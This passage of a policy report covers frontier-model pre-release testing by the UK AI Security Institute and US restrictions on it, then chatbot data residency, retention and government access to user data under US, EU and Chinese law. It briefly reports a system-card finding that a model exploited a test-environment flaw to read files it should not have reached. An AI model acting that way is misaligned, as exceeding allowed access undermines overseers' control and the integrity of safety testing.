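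On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official justified the request by saying "they're American companies", and added that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

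Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 also suggests that the US government was involved. Anthropic limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was coordinating with the government to expand access in the US and abroad. Neither company would comment on the request, so outsiders cannot be sure whether Anthropic was following it on 1 September or had made its own decision.

The official's claim of a consistent policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to GPT-6 Astra, unless American testers had already finished with that model. A rule that the United States tests first does not necessarily exclude Britain from pre-release testing, but it did with Mythos 5.1 because Anthropic released the model before AISI's turn.

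The request also covered models meant for the general public. OpenAI and Anthropic had launched GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that US officials wanted to review the new models before foreign partners saw them.

Accounts of the government's wider role also conflict. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the latest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One of them said that future releases to partners would need explicit government approval. In the same report, a White House official replied that testing was voluntary and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies".

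Both can be true in a narrow sense, because a developer may follow a request it has no legal duty to follow, particularly after the June order. In September, the White House most likely asked and the companies complied, without a formal order that anyone could have challenged in court.

### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, so American developers could again share models with AISI before release. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

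The next Mythos model suggests that the report was right. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November with a system card, the technical report published with a model. The contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show that the card has a section on testing by AISI, so AISI very probably had the model before release. It is unclear whether AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same month.

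Britain was excluded from testing one Mythos model, and perhaps a few others, before release. The interruption was short, but British ministers had no formal way to end it and could only try to persuade the White House to change its mind.

### Voluntary testing or a legal right

AISI has no power to compel a developer to hand over a model. Supporters of this arrangement can point to its speed, since the institute published its findings on Mythos Preview within about a week, before most European agencies had arranged a conversation. A regulator that has to formally request access, wait for a reply and then argue over the scope of the request would struggle to work that quickly.

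Developers may also be more open with a tester that can't fine them. Anthropic let AISI use Mythos 5 without the model's cyber safeguards and then investigated the results with the institute. A company's lawyers might have resisted if bad results could be used as evidence in a penalty case.

In return for access, AISI's staff can find problems that the developer has missed. The institute recruited prominent researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and can pay more than standard government rates. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. If so, the United States also loses useful safety findings when it keeps models from Britain. Brundage called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent".

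Critics think an institute in this position depends too heavily on the companies it examines. The developer chooses which models to share, when to share them and how much of each to reveal. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote after the Mythos 5.1 decision that such an institute "has no teeth", and called for mandatory independent testing. A legal duty would also cover developers that never volunteer. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had complained in April that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle the risks of Mythos Preview.

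A British testing law would probably not have secured early testing of Mythos 5.1, though Newton-Rex is right about the weakness. Parliament could make early testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations and had no British sales to lose. A developer releasing a model to everyone could have delayed its British launch until Washington was satisfied. If the White House had issued a binding order instead of a request, the developer would have had to break one country's law or stay out of Britain.

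Such a law would be strongest against London-based Google DeepMind, though the US government could still order Google not to share its models.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see a British-led network of testing institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any UK strategy that relies on AISI for more than two years "unserious". The October reversal is evidence against the idea that access was already ending, but it doesn't remove the dependence he describes.

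A government could also combine voluntary and compulsory testing, relying on cooperation for early access and using a legal power to require testing only when developers refuse. That power is of little use without skilled testers, and building a team of them takes longer than passing a law.

### The UK institute and the EU AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office has the legal powers that AISI lacks, but less expertise. According to The Decoder, by April AISI had £100 million in public funding and more than 100 technical staff, and had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models before their public launch. The AI Office had a similar number of staff overall, but most did not work on AI safety. It had struggled to hire because its pay scales were rigid and its hiring process was so slow that candidates took other jobs.

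Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, so unwillingness to cooperate doesn't fully explain the gap. The AI Office was also already talking to Anthropic when Mythos Preview appeared, though the Commission would not say whether those talks covered the model.

The law's timing is a further problem. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, said that the EU was sidelined in April because Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on the market. The Commission's guidelines leave some room to disagree, because they treat a developer's internal use of a model as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a product or service offered in the EU, or affects the rights of people there. Applying this to a model used mainly by American companies to find software flaws would still have been difficult.

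The Commission has a stronger case once Anthropic sells the corresponding Fable model in Europe. Fable and Mythos still share an underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the AI Office could ask to evaluate that model even if no one in Europe had Mythos. But the model would already be in use by then. Nobody has yet tested whether the Act also lets the office demand a version without Fable's safeguards.

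The office's known requests to OpenAI and Anthropic were for documents and information, which can reveal things that testing can't, such as how many incidents a company has had. AISI can ask about these things too, but the company may decline to answer.

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 through months of talks with Anthropic, not through the AI Act. The EU's first known hands-on access to a Mythos model was therefore voluntary, like Britain's.

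### What governments can learn without early access

Most governments have no early access to models, but they can learn a good deal from what developers publish. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 says that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for designing new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. The Mythos 5.1 card reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

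A government can compare developers' system cards to find gaps in their reporting. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and others from OpenAI and Google. The review, by a Norwegian research centre, assessed how open and verifiable the reporting was and did not test the models. Such a review can reveal missing measurements, but it can't show whether the published ones are correct.

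AISI's published results give other countries an independent check on some of the developers' claims. The institute has evaluated frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A ministry in Nairobi can read that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step network attack in two of ten attempts and passed 71.4% of expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The institute warns that its simulations lack some of the defences of real networks and that ordinary users may not get the same performance, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

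The trend in models' cyber capabilities may be more useful to a small government than any single score. In November 2025 AISI estimated that these capabilities were doubling every eight months in frontier models. It shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. AISI could not tell whether this was a lasting acceleration or a single jump. Even so, a government can use these estimates to decide how quickly its agencies need to repair known flaws.

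Once a model is on sale, a government can test how it handles local languages, how often it gives wrong answers about local law and how easily users can get past its safeguards. The government learns much less about the model's most dangerous abilities. ITPro reported that Fable 5 was designed to fall back on the older, weaker Opus 4.8 for high-risk requests, so a ministry that asked it to attack a test network might have been measuring Opus 4.8 instead.

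A government without pre-release access can't check what the model would do without safeguards, or use that version to find flaws in its own power grid or tax system. Since November, organisations working in cybersecurity have been able to apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos 5.2, which could help some national agencies. But Anthropic decides whom to accept, and an agency that joins after release has missed the weeks when it could have fixed flaws before other users had the model.

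## Where user data is stored and processed

A hospital that uses a foreign AI model has to think about its patients' data as well as its access to the model. One chatbot conversation can leave data in several countries, and a provider's promise to keep data in Europe usually covers only part of that data.

### Residency, localisation and sovereignty

Data residency is a promise or setting that keeps certain data "at rest" (saved on a disk) in a chosen country or region. Inference residency is a further promise that the model will also process requests in that region. Data localisation is a legal duty to store or process data inside a country.

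Data sovereignty has no settled definition. In the strict sense, it means that only one state has legal power over the data, so no foreign government can demand it. Companies often use the term to refer only to where data is located. Google's *Data regions support for the Gemini app now available* (2026), for example, presents control over where data is stored as a way to meet "data sovereignty requirements".

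Local storage, local processing and legal requirements to keep data in a country can each exist without the others. A company in Tokyo can have OpenAI store its ChatGPT Enterprise chats in Japan, but OpenAI doesn't promise to run the model there. Anthropic lets some businesses keep Claude's computation in the United States, but treats storage location separately. A country could require clinics to keep patient records within its borders even if no AI provider offered storage there.

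A German firm whose chats are stored on an American company's disks in Frankfurt has data residency but not data sovereignty in the strict sense. Estonia has something close to sovereignty without residency for the backups of government databases that it keeps in a Luxembourg data centre. Under a 2017 treaty, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the centre without Estonia's consent.

### A conversation from a Munich hospital

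Suppose a doctor in Munich uploads a patient's discharge letter to ChatGPT as a PDF and asks for a summary. She uses her hospital's ChatGPT Enterprise account, which has European residency for both storage and inference. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* describes what stays in the region and what may leave it, as of late November 2026. The region covers the European Economic Area and Switzerland, so the hospital can't require that the data stay in Germany.

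1. The doctor signs in. OpenAI may store her login, the hospital's billing details and the workspace's name and settings outside Europe.
2. She uploads the letter and types her prompt. Ordinary processors (CPUs) extract the text from the PDF and route the request to the model. OpenAI may do this work outside Europe.
3. The model writes the summary on graphics processors (GPUs), which are in Europe because the hospital has inference residency.
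4. If ChatGPT searches the web or uses a connected app along the way, the information it sends goes to another company, which handles it under its own terms and in its own locations.
5. OpenAI saves the prompt, the letter and the summary in Europe, and keeps the backups there too.

The patient's details can therefore leave Europe even though the saved chat does not. The hospital can switch off web search and connected apps, and the doctor can avoid the PDF conversion by pasting in the text, but OpenAI may still route her request through another region. OpenAI says it automatically deletes data it holds temporarily outside the region once it no longer needs it. The promise does not cover anything the doctor saves on her own laptop.

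It is less clear where providers store the copies of conversations they keep to detect abuse, such as fraud or hacking. OpenAI's terms for Enterprise customers allow logs without content to leave the region, but don't specify a location for any monitoring copy of the conversation.

A small medical practice would probably buy the cheaper ChatGPT Business, and OpenAI is much more explicit about where that product's data goes. According to an August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Where your ChatGPT Business content is stored*, even if a practice chooses European storage, a copy of every prompt and response is stored in the United States for a limited time. The storage choice also doesn't apply to inference.

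Authorised OpenAI employees may read Enterprise conversations to resolve incidents, to recover a conversation with the user's permission, or where the law requires it, according to Usercentrics, a privacy software company. OpenAI's data residency terms cover the location of disks and GPUs but not of employees, so an engineer in San Francisco might open a chat stored in Europe.

If the hospital bought ChatGPT Enterprise through Amazon's online marketplace, it could still store chats in Europe, but inference residency would be available only in the United States. Changing the inference setting affects only new conversations, and features still in testing have no residency at all.

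OpenAI's regional data options are recent. The company introduced European storage for new ChatGPT Enterprise customers in February 2025. When it extended storage to more regions later that year, it still offered in-region inference only in the United States, VentureBeat reported. It added European inference in January 2026, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing data residency in Europe* (2025).

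### Free accounts and DeepSeek

If the same doctor uses a free ChatGPT account at home to ask about her patient, she can't choose a region. OpenAI offers that choice to eligible Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and API customers and is gradually adding Business accounts, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*. Its promise not to train on conversations by default likewise covers its business products but not free accounts.

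Unlike the other large providers, Mistral hosts data in the EU by default. Mistral's *Where do you store my data or my Organization's data?* lists an exception for customers who use its American API endpoint and states that some features temporarily send data elsewhere. Hosting data in the EU doesn't limit what the company keeps, however. Mistral's *Privacy Policy* warns that its chat assistant may save health details from a prompt as a "Memory" to personalise later answers.

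In its February 2026 privacy policy, DeepSeek names Hangzhou DeepSeek, a company registered in China, as the data controller for its own app, meaning the party legally responsible for users' personal data. In an earlier version, DeepSeek said it kept the information it collected on servers in China. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that European users' data goes directly to China, without passing through a European subsidiary.

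DeepSeek stored users' data in China, but South Korea's regulator found in 2025 that DeepSeek had also sent users' data to companies in the United States. Users who run the open-weight models outside DeepSeek's own service avoid these transfers.

### How the main providers compare

Where a model's user data is stored and processed can depend on who sells the model. Anthropic stores the data of its direct business customers in the United States and may process their requests in the US, Europe, Asia or Australia, according to its *Where are your servers located?*. It may also carry out safety reviews and product support in any country where it or its affiliates operate. API customers can restrict inference to the United States but not to Europe, according to Anthropic's *Data residency*.

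A European company that wants both storage and inference in Europe has to buy Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud. InfoQ (2026) reported in July that Microsoft offered no European data zone for Claude. In late November 2026, Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* listed the option on Microsoft's cloud as "coming soon".

When demand peaks, Microsoft may process European customers' requests to its Copilot assistant in the United States, Canada or Australia, while their stored data stays where it is. This "flex routing" is on by default for eligible organisations that joined after 25 March 2026, so an administrator who wants processing to stay in Europe has to switch it off. In late 2025, Microsoft also announced plans to process Copilot requests within individual countries, including Germany in 2026.

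The data involved in a single request can be stored in two countries. Microsoft gives the example of a user in Canada who asks Copilot to rewrite a paragraph in a French colleague's document. The prompt and the suggested versions stay in Canada, while the document stays in France.

Customers sometimes have to choose between keeping data in their region and using a newer model. In August 2026, Google's business customers in the EU could use Gemini 3.6 Flash only through Google's global region, according to *Data residency for Gemini Enterprise Standard and Plus Editions*. An administrator who turned the model on had to accept a warning that traffic would go there. OpenAI's API offers GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra with data residency only in the United States and Europe, so a customer in India who wants local storage has to use another model.

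Choosing a fixed region can also cost more. OpenAI charges API customers 10% extra for data residency on its newer models, and Anthropic charges the same for US-only inference. Mistral's *Regional inference* lists a 10% surcharge for its European and American endpoints. Although Mistral is a European company, it doesn't promise where the model runs on its default endpoint.

The table gives the companies' own terms on the dates shown.

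| Product | Storage | Computation | Who can choose | Main exceptions | Terms as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Australia, Canada, Europe, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, UAE, UK, US | Europe, UAE, US | New customers for storage; eligible customers for computation | Logins, billing, CPU work, connected apps | Nov 2026 |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT Business | Region chosen at checkout | No promise | Some customers, during a gradual rollout | US copy of all prompts and responses | Aug 2026 |
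| OpenAI: API | Same ten regions as Enterprise | Europe, US; UAE for a few models | Eligible customers; regions outside the US need extra approval | Account and usage data | Nov 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude API | US | US, or no fixed region | API customers | No region setting for Claude 4.5 and older models | Nov 2026 |
| Anthropic: Claude through Amazon or Google | Europe, US, Asia-Pacific; Canada through Amazon only | Same as storage | Customers of those clouds | Some features vary by cloud | Nov 2026 |
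| Google: Gemini app in Workspace | Europe, US | Europe, US | Most business editions for storage; higher editions or add-ons for computation | Logs, cached content, Gemini Notebook | Nov 2026 |
| Microsoft: 365 Copilot | The EU and 16 listed countries, based on where the customer signed up | EU, for customers there who switch off flex routing | Business customers; some options need add-ons | Anthropic's models, which are off by default in the EU and UK; web searches | June 2026 |
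| Mistral: API | EU by default; US with the US endpoint | EU and nearby EFTA countries, or US | API customers who use a regional endpoint | Agents, batch jobs and file storage; account data | July–Aug 2026 |

Customers have to trust AI companies for most information about where their data is stored and processed. Mistral suggests that customers log the address of the endpoint they called, but this proves only what they requested. Anthropic's API returns a label naming the region where inference ran, but the company itself reports this. Neither method lets customers such as hospitals independently verify which data centre handled a request.

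### Zero data retention

Storage location matters less when user data is not retained. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a similar limit for Anthropic's API, with exceptions for enforcing the company's usage policy and complying with the law.

Under a zero data retention agreement, as Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines it, the company doesn't store prompts or responses at rest after it returns the answer. A government that later demanded those conversations from the provider would get none, wherever the servers are. But the provider still has to process the data somewhere, so Mistral advises that a customer may need both zero retention and a fixed region.

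Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic keeps the results of the automated classifiers that check for misuse. OpenAI keeps any image that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material for human review. It may also hold encrypted data from prompts on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours. Features that rely on stored files or saved conversations can't work without retention.

Under these terms, the Munich hospital could get firmer protection by building its own tool on OpenAI's European API than by using ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI requires such customers to have zero data retention or another approved limit on abuse monitoring. It decrypts their requests and runs the model in Europe. The hospital would have to save the conversations itself, on servers of its choosing.

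Zero retention has become harder to get for the most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, including those of customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may, for example, send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one gets through. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations, but a small group of reviewers can open them if automated systems flag something.

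Anthropic says that when customers use these models through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the retained data stays in that cloud. This identifies the company holding the data but not the country where it is stored. InfoQ found that on Microsoft's cloud, automatic safeguards can send flagged content to Anthropic for review.

A hospital that relied on zero retention now has to accept 30 days of storage, stay with a less capable model or obtain an exception. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exception that lets eligible customers use Fable with zero retention in their own internal applications. Anthropic intended to replace this exception with a system that can keep the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls, and planned to introduce that system in phases from autumn 2026. OpenAI offers something similar, with automated safety checks and customer-controlled storage.

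Customer-run storage is a promising compromise because the customer could choose the country where data is stored while the developer could still look for patterns of misuse. But the customer needs staff to run it, which a large hospital may have and a village practice won't.

### After data has trained a model

A provider may also use conversations to train later models. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and it applies the same default to its ChatGPT business plans. Consumers usually have less protection. Anthropic may train on consumer chats, and opting out doesn't cover conversations flagged for safety review, according to ConductAtlas, a site that analyses companies' terms. *DeepSeek* (2025), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, advised companies that DeepSeek's January 2025 policy gave the company broad rights to train on users' data.

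Developers disclose little about where they train their models. The residency terms in the table cover storage and inference, but not where future training runs will take place. In 2024 Anthropic stated that it trained and hosted its models only on American servers, but warned that this might change. It has since begun hosting them on several continents. American developers probably still do most of their training in the United States, where the largest data centres are.

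Once training is over, the data no longer has a location in the ordinary sense, because training adjusts billions of parameters and no single one holds a particular conversation. Most details leave no recoverable trace, but a model can memorise some passages, as the Munich court found OpenAI's models had done with German song lyrics. Any memorised passage is copied along with the weights, whether to the developer's other data centres or, for an open-weight model, to private computers in any country.

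Deleting a chat doesn't change a model already trained on it. The developer can train a new version without the chat or filter the model's answers, but it can't take back weights that other people have downloaded. A user who wants to control where a chat ends up has to keep it out of training.

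## Which governments can demand user data

Governments can still obtain chats that are excluded from training, because the provider usually still has a copy. Ordering the company to hand over that copy is usually easier than seizing an encrypted disk, since an engineer in Seattle can open a file stored in Dublin within seconds. Whether the order succeeds depends on who controls the data.

### The Microsoft Ireland case and the CLOUD Act

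In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails in a Microsoft account that investigators linked to drug trafficking. Microsoft handed over the account details it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were in its Dublin data centre. The warrant rested on the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts when providers may disclose customers' messages and sets out how the government can compel them to, but didn't mention data stored abroad.

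The government argued that no search would take place in Ireland, because Microsoft's staff could retrieve and disclose the emails from within the United States. It added that courts had long made companies produce paper records from foreign branches. Microsoft replied that the emails belonged to its customer, that copying them in Dublin was a search in Dublin, and that the United States could ask Ireland for help under a treaty. Two judges agreed with the government, but in July 2016 an appeals court agreed with Microsoft. It reasoned that the Act protects privacy and that the invasion of privacy would happen in Ireland, where Microsoft would access the emails.

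That ruling made the data's location decisive, a test that fit Microsoft's systems better than Google's. Microsoft kept emails near the country the customer named when signing up. Google split files into pieces and moved them automatically between countries, so it couldn't always tell where a message was. Several judges elsewhere refused to follow the appeals court, and the Supreme Court heard the dispute in February 2018.

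Congress settled the question before the Supreme Court could rule on it. The CLOUD Act of March 2018 requires a provider to disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the Act, and in April the Court dismissed the earlier case, United States v. Microsoft, without deciding which side was right. Microsoft had supported the Act, which gave it a clear rule and a limited right to object.

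### What counts as control

The CLOUD Act doesn't define "control". American courts take the term from the rules on evidence in civil lawsuits, where it covers records that a company has a legal right to obtain. Some courts, including those in New York, also include records that the company could obtain in practice. Under either definition, a parent company normally controls the records of a subsidiary it wholly owns.

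European users of ChatGPT have a contract with an Irish company. In its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) directs police outside Ireland to seek these users' data through Irish legal process, with some exceptions. The policy doesn't bind an American judge, who could ask whether OpenAI's managers in San Francisco can retrieve the records. No court is known to have ruled on this question for ChatGPT.

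The test applies only if American courts have jurisdiction over the company, which they usually lack if it has no customers, staff or assets in the United States. Investigators need the same warrant or subpoena as they would for data stored in the country. The Act doesn't require a provider to decrypt data it has no key for.

The CLOUD Act is also limited to companies that carry electronic communications or that store and process data for the public, as defined in the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Whether a chatbot fits either definition is unsettled. On 3 December 2026, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, found that OpenAI had failed to show that the 1986 law applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She was deciding whether to keep court records sealed, and her finding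 concerned only what OpenAI had proved.

If other courts go further and hold that the Act doesn't apply, prosecutors would lose little, because they could use ordinary search warrants or grand jury subpoenas. Courts have applied the control test to those subpoenas for decades. But users could lose the protection of the same 1986 law, which forbids providers to voluntarily disclose the contents of messages to most outsiders, including private litigants.

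A provider can object that obeying an American order would break another country's law. The CLOUD Act gives the provider 14 days to object, but only if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and the other country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Only Britain and Australia had such agreements in force at the start of 2026. In other cases, such as an order for a German customer's data, the provider has to rely on an older doctrine under which judges weigh the two countries' interests, the importance of the evidence and whether investigators could get it another way. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that a foreign law against disclosure doesn't stop an American court from ordering it.

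Other countries apply similar tests. In September 2025 an Ontario court ordered OVHcloud, a French company with a Canadian subsidiary, to give Canada's federal police customer data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud objected that French law forbids it to send such data except through official channels. A European provider that expands abroad may therefore face the same conflicting legal demands as an American one.

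### Warrants and intelligence directives

In an American criminal investigation, police or prosecutors who want a search warrant must show a judge probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. They can often get a user's name and payment details with a subpoena, which doesn't need a judge's prior approval. OpenAI discloses the content of chats to American authorities only with a warrant or its equivalent, except in emergencies. It tells the user beforehand unless the law forbids this or notice would be dangerous or counterproductive. Anthropic has a similar policy and also encourages agencies to ask a business customer for the data directly.

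Intelligence agencies have had much broader power over foreigners' data under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write rules for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collect. A secret court, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, reviews these rules once a year but doesn't approve individual targets. The agencies can then direct providers to hand over the communications of any foreigner they believe to be abroad, if they expect to obtain foreign intelligence. They don't need to suspect the person of a crime, and the target isn't told. The US government estimates that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

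Congress extended Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) from April 2026 to 12 June, then let it lapse. Collection did not stop, because transition rules keep existing directives in force until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal*, 2026). The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the latest annual rules on 17 March 2026, so the Brennan Center, a legal advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until March 2027.

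Defense One (2026) reported that it is less certain whether the agencies may add new targets in the meantime. Providers might also refuse to cooperate, but the court can order them to comply and hold them in contempt. The court ruled in 2008 that it kept this power after an earlier surveillance law expired. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that both civil liberties groups and supporters of the programme expect a challenge by a provider to fail.

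In November the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law, possibly through the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes opposition from senators such as Ron Wyden, who want agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' communications. A user in Germany would gain nothing from that requirement. She would gain much more if Congress did nothing, because after March 2027 the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the person is a foreign power or its agent. American agencies could still spy abroad without a provider's help.

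A Section 702 directive probably applies to data stored in Europe. The American law professor Stephen Vladeck concluded this in a 2021 opinion for Germany's data protection authorities, reasoning that the power depends on whether the provider is subject to American jurisdiction. In 2024, Congress widened the definition of a provider to include other services with access to equipment that stores or transmits communications. An AI company might therefore have to obey a directive even if the 1986 law doesn't cover chatbots.

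### Civil lawsuits and the New York Times orders

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant records from the other. Lawyers write the demands themselves, and a judge usually intervenes only when someone objects. Lawyers can also subpoena companies that aren't part of the case. OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it answers such a request, "where legally possible and appropriate".

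The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws required it to delete. The order covered consumer accounts and most API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or customers with zero data retention.

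The May order made no exception for Europeans, who have a legal right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. OpenAI complained that the order conflicted with European law but complied. The conflict was perhaps less clear than OpenAI suggested, since the right to erasure doesn't apply to data that someone needs for a legal claim. It is doubtful, though, that this exception covers millions of chats kept in case some prove relevant. Users could do little about the order because Wang refused to let individuals join the case to object. The parties agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep new chats from 26 September 2025, though it had to keep much of what it had already saved.

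In November 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, after removing details that identify users. OpenAI had offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations relevant to the newspaper's claims. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Both judges accepted that users had a privacy interest, but found that the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could read the chats protected it adequately. These protections are imperfect because people often describe their jobs, families and illnesses in ways that software may not recognise as identifying.

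Neither order depended on where OpenAI stored the conversations. Whether a customer's data was kept out of the case depended more on the customer's contract than on their location. A German company with a zero-retention contract kept its data out, while an American with a free account did not.

### China's access laws

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work and keep it secret. The country's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to help the police and state security agencies, and its Data Security Law of 2021 requires companies to cooperate when these agencies collect data for national security or a criminal investigation. The agencies must follow "strict" approval procedures, but these are internal, and no independent court has to authorise a demand. Officials can withhold notice from the user if secrecy rules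 apply or if notice would obstruct their work.

Lawyers disagree about how far China's intelligence law extends. Some read it as a power to demand anything from any Chinese company, including its foreign subsidiaries. Others read it as a general statement of civic duty, with the real powers in other statutes, and point out that it also requires agencies to respect individuals' rights. The narrower reading gives foreign users little protection in practice, because a Chinese company has no independent court in which to argue for it.

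DeepSeek's app is the simplest case because a Chinese company controls the data and has stored it in China. There is little public evidence of how often Chinese agencies ask for chatbot conversations, and no Chinese developer is known to publish figures on these requests as the American companies do.

### Four orders for one conversation

Both the EU and China have laws meant to stop companies from simply obeying foreign orders. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, an order from a foreign court or authority to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The article doesn't rule out transfers on other legal grounds, such as a threat to someone's life, but European regulators hold that a foreign order alone isn't enough. A company that transfers data unlawfully can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

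China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. The country's personal information law does the same for personal data.

Suppose an architect in Hamburg discusses a client with an American company's chatbot, and the conversation is stored in Frankfurt. The company serves her through an Irish subsidiary and can read the chats it stores. The table shows what four orders could achieve.

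| Order | Who orders and reviews | Can it reach the chat? | Is the user told? | Conflict with EU law | If the disk were in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US criminal warrant | Prosecutors apply; a judge decides | Yes, if the American company controls the data | Usually by the provider, unless a judge forbids it | Article 48, unless the request goes through a treaty | Staff in China would need official approval to hand it over |
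| US Section 702 directive | Agencies pick the target; a secret court reviews the general rules | Probably, while current directives last | No | Article 48, but European regulators are unlikely to find out | Same rule, but secrecy would prevent the provider from asking for approval |
| German police request | Police or prosecutors apply; a judge decides on content | Yes, through the Irish subsidiary, though perhaps slowly | Yes, often afterwards | None; US law may bar the American parent from answering | Germany would have to ask Beijing for help |
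| US civil court order | The other side's lawyers demand it; a judge settles objections | Yes, if the provider controls it and the chat is relevant | Sometimes | Article 48 | Approval needed, though American judges have often ordered disclosure anyway |

The German police could find it harder than the American police to get a German's chat from a German data centre. They could seize the disk, but it would probably be encrypted. Since August 2026 an EU regulation has let judges in one member state order a provider's office in another to produce electronic evidence, wherever it is stored, normally within ten days and in emergencies within eight hours. The regulation covers storage services only if storage is a "defining component" of what they offer. ChatGPT saves conversations, but people mainly use it to get answers, so a provider could argue that the regulation doesn't apply. If it didn't,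 the police would need help from the Irish authorities, or from the American authorities if only the parent company could retrieve the chat.

If an American warrant demands a chat that European law forbids the provider to hand over, the provider has to break one of the two laws unless a judge withdraws the order. American judges can impose daily fines or jail managers for contempt. No European regulator is known to have fined a provider for obeying an American warrant, so an American company has a strong incentive to obey it.

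On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the legal affairs director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without France's consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. He explained that Microsoft contests requests it considers unfounded but has to obey valid ones. His testimony shows that Microsoft would comply if it lost in court, but gives no reason to think that such orders are common.

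### How often governments ask

OpenAI's reports show a steep rise in government requests. The table combines its figures for late 2024, late 2025 and the first half of 2026.

| Requests to OpenAI | July–Dec 2024 | July–Dec 2025 | Jan–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details, such as name and payments | 57 | 224 | 620 |
| Content of conversations and files | 13 | 75 | 146 |
| Emergencies | 1 | 10 | 28 |

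The total grew elevenfold in 18 months, from 71 to 794. Part of the increase must reflect ChatGPT's growth, but investigators have also learned that chats can be useful evidence. In the second half of 2025, when ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content, covering 84 accounts. It granted one of the ten emergency requests.

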